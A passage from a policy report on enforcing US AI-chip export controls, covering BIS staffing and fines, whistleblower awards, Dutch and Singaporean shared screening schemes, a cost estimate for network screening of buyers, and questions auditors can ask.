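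Policy researchers with quite different politics want BIS to have more money. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked Congress to fund more officers and modern systems to counter evasion networks and shell companies. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* reports that BIS's licensing division has 218 employees for over 30,000 applications a year, or about 140 each. Those figures predate the November 2026 rule, which added chip sales to five more countries.

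More people won't help much if they keep reviewing one company at a time. According to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026), the Commerce Department asked for 290 new enforcement agents and only 23 support specialists. Agents make visits and build cases, but comparing thousands of buyers is mostly work for analysts. GAO found in 2025 that BIS had grown from 403 funded positions in fiscal 2013 to 585 without a long-term workforce plan. The serial-number registry that Avellar and Grunewald propose would still need someone to compare its entries, because a front company can register its chips correctly on the day it buys them.

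Sellers also need to be able to talk to BIS. Powers (2026) writes in *Mind the Gap* that BIS is engaging less with industry as it concentrates on enforcement. This shift may produce larger fines, but it also makes a seller less likely to call BIS about two buyers with the same lender.

### Fines and whistleblower awards

David Peters, BIS's head of enforcement, considers the maximum fine too low. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, Peters (2026) compares export law's fixed limit of about $374,000 per violation with the limit of about $1.2 million in the law on arms exports. The comparison hardly matters for AI servers, because export law also allows fines of up to twice the sale's value, which is higher than its fixed limit. That would be $600,000 for a single $300,000 server and $38.4 million for Example Cloud's order. In February 2026, Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing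 equipment, agreed to pay $252 million, the legal maximum.

Lutnick told Congress that new agents would pay for themselves in fines. The record partly supports him. In fiscal 2025, BIS enforcement had $87 million and generated $192 million in penalties, plus more than $81 million in forfeitures. But a single $95 million penalty against the software company Cadence would account for about half of the $192 million. Front companies, unlike large, solvent ones, usually can't pay fines like that. If BIS judged its agents by the money they brought in, they would have little reason to pursue companies like Hao Global.

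Whistleblowers could give BIS inside information that files and fines don't provide. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a Senate bill introduced in 2025, would pay them 10% to 30% of the fines that the government collects with their help. On a $38.4 million fine, they would receive $3.8 million to $11.5 million. A compliance officer whose boss keeps lifting holds would have a strong reason to call BIS, and so would a technician who notices that a tenant's servers never run.

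Such awards would work better against sellers than against front companies. A warehouse worker who exposes a shell company would get nothing from an award set as a percentage of the fine, because nobody can collect the fine, so the government would need to pay some awards from a separate fund. Large awards also attract false or malicious tips, which take up investigators' time.

### A shared clearing house and the Dutch example

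Dutch banks have already tried pooled screening. ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos and de Volksbank set up Transactie Monitoring Nederland (TMNL) in 2020 to look for money laundering across their business customers' payments. TMNL received pseudonymized payment records, searched them for patterns that no single bank could see, and sent alerts to the banks, which investigated them.

A 2022 bill in the Netherlands would have given joint monitoring a firmer legal basis and extended it to consumers' payments above €100. The Dutch data protection authority called this unprecedented mass surveillance. In 2024 the European Union adopted an anti-money-laundering regulation, which will apply from July 2027. It allows banks to share information mainly about customers who already present a higher risk, or whose risk the banks can't assess without more information. The Dutch banks decided, also in 2024,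 to wind down TMNL in its existing form.

The regulation restricted the information sharing that made TMNL useful. If eight companies split a chip order and none looks risky alone, their files can't be combined under a rule that permits sharing information only about risky customers.

Pseudonyms don't solve this, because EU privacy law generally still protects data that someone can trace back to a person. They also make matching harder. If each seller replaced a director's name with a scrambled code before sending it, "Chen Weiming" and "Tan Wei Ming" would produce two unrelated codes, and the clearing house wouldn't learn that they might be the same man. Codes made from his passport number would match, but only if both sellers had asked for the number and he had used the same passport.

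Singapore has taken a narrower legal route. Since April 2024, its central bank has run COSMIC, a platform on which six large banks can share information about customers who show several signs of financial crime. A specific law protects the banks that use it. COSMIC covers the misuse of companies and the financing of weapons proliferation, which are both closely related to the chip problem. But like the EU regulation, it allows sharing only after a customer looks suspicious.

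A chip clearing house would have some advantages over TMNL. It would handle perhaps a few thousand companies instead of millions of people, and it could leave out prices, which would reduce the competition concerns. But it would still have to handle personal data about directors and owners, and a reseller that wanted fewer questions could still choose not to join.

BIS is probably the best body to do the comparison. Sellers can give it their files without showing them to competitors, and it can tell them to hold an order without saying why. It could also make reports from foreign server makers a licence condition. Sellers would still screen their own customers, and Nvidia would supply serial numbers and repair claims. This depends heavily on BIS reading what it receives, and its record with its own watch list is a reason for regular outside audits.

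### Singapore, Malaysia and lawful buyers

Singapore and Malaysia have reason to dislike any such system. Tan See Leng, a Singaporean minister, told parliament in February 2025 that the country isn't legally obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although it expects companies there to obey the laws that apply to them. Both countries also restrict the transfer of personal data abroad. A Malaysian director might reasonably object to an American agency keeping a copy of her passport just because her company bought servers.

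They also worry about investment. Much of the recent growth in Johor, Malaysia, has come from data centers, and lenders will hesitate if an unexplained alarm in Washington can stop server deliveries. The chip industry's trade association, SIA (2025), made a related complaint about the AI Diffusion Rule, objecting that it imposed licensing on mainstream products "regardless of use case or cluster size".

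These objections are strongest against controls on whole countries. The November 2026 rule makes every buyer in Singapore and Malaysia without an American parent wait for a licence, however good its record. A network screen would delay only the buyers it flags, so an honest Malaysian cloud company might well prefer it, if good screening led BIS to relax the licence rule. But the company has little assurance that BIS would do so. The day after the rule took effect, President Trump said "We're not allowing data centers to go into other countries", as EconoTimes reports. If that became policy, screening would not help companies like this one.

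A buyer should at least learn that it is on hold, get a deadline for a decision, and be able to correct a wrong match. The screener needn't reveal which link triggered the hold. Singapore and Malaysia could also search their own registers of beneficial owners and return only a yes or no, so the records would stay in each country.

### A year of screening in numbers

Nobody has published the cost of a network screen for chips, so this estimate uses assumptions that readers can replace. It is based on the invented network check from the earlier example, which flags 56 of 2,000 buyers a year. Of those 56, 16 are diverters, compared with the six that checking each buyer separately would catch.

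The Commerce Department's request for 313 enforcement staff at nearly $152 million works out at about $486,000 per person, including overheads. At 1,800 working hours a year, that is $270 an hour. Suppose an investigator spends 40 hours on each alarm, and half the alarms also need a site visit that takes 80 hours and costs $10,000 in travel:

**cost per alarm = (40 × $270) + ½ × (80 × $270 + $10,000) = $26,600**

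The 56 alarms would then cost about $1.5 million and take two or three people to handle. Data, software and the analysts who run it might cost another $5 million. The second column shows the costs if the screen works much worse, each case costs twice as much, and each hold lasts four weeks instead of two.

| | Central case | Poor screen |
|---|---|---|
| Diverters caught | 16 | 8 |
| Honest buyers flagged | 40 | 198 |
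| Cost of investigating alarms | $1.5 million | $11 million |
| Data, software and analysts | $5 million | $10 million |
| Total | $6.5 million | $21 million |
| Cost per diverter beyond the six | $0.65 million | $10.5 million |
| Rent that honest buyers lose during holds | $13.8 million | $136 million |

In the central case, the whole programme costs about a third of Example Cloud's $19.2 million order. Even the poor screen spends less per extra diverter than that one order is worth. (The price is only a rough measure of the benefit. The harm from diverted chips depends on who gets them, and a blocked group may find other chips.)

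The last row assumes that each honest buyer has 512 chips and would rent them out around the clock at $2 an hour each, so a two-week hold costs it about $344,000. In both cases honest buyers lose more than the screener spends, and with the poor screen their losses alone come to $68 million for each extra diverter. Most of this loss is avoidable, because buyers often wait weeks or months for AI servers anyway, and an investigator who starts when the buyer places the order can finish before the servers are ready. If the screener waits until the day of shipment, honest buyers lose the full amount.

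### What an outside reviewer should ask for

A company or agency can have screening software, a chief compliance officer and a long manual, and still check buyers one at a time. An auditor, board member or congressional investigator could find out whether it screens networks by asking for specific records.

| Ask for | Evidence that it examines networks | Evidence that it stops at the buyer |
|---|---|---|
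| The last ten refusals | For each, a search for linked buyers and a decision on their orders | A blocked name |
| One large approved order | Records of who paid, who lent the money and how much power the site has free, from sources other than the buyer | A complete form and a clean list search |
| Two customers known to share a director under different spellings | The system links them, or a reviewer already has | Two separate files |
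| Every hold lifted in the past year | Who lifted it and on what evidence, with nobody from sales deciding | An email from a senior salesperson |
| Alarm statistics | How many alarms were right, how long each took, and what random checks of low-scoring buyers found | The number of names screened |
| The last warning from BIS, a supplier or a landlord | The date it arrived and the date the company searched its other orders | A note in one customer's file |

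With the agreement of one or two senior people, the reviewer can also test the screening by submitting several invented orders through different salespeople or, at an agency, different licensing officers. Each file is plausible and contains no name on any list, but the invented buyers share a lender and have all leased the same hall in Johor. The reviewer then checks whether anyone connects the orders before approving the last one.
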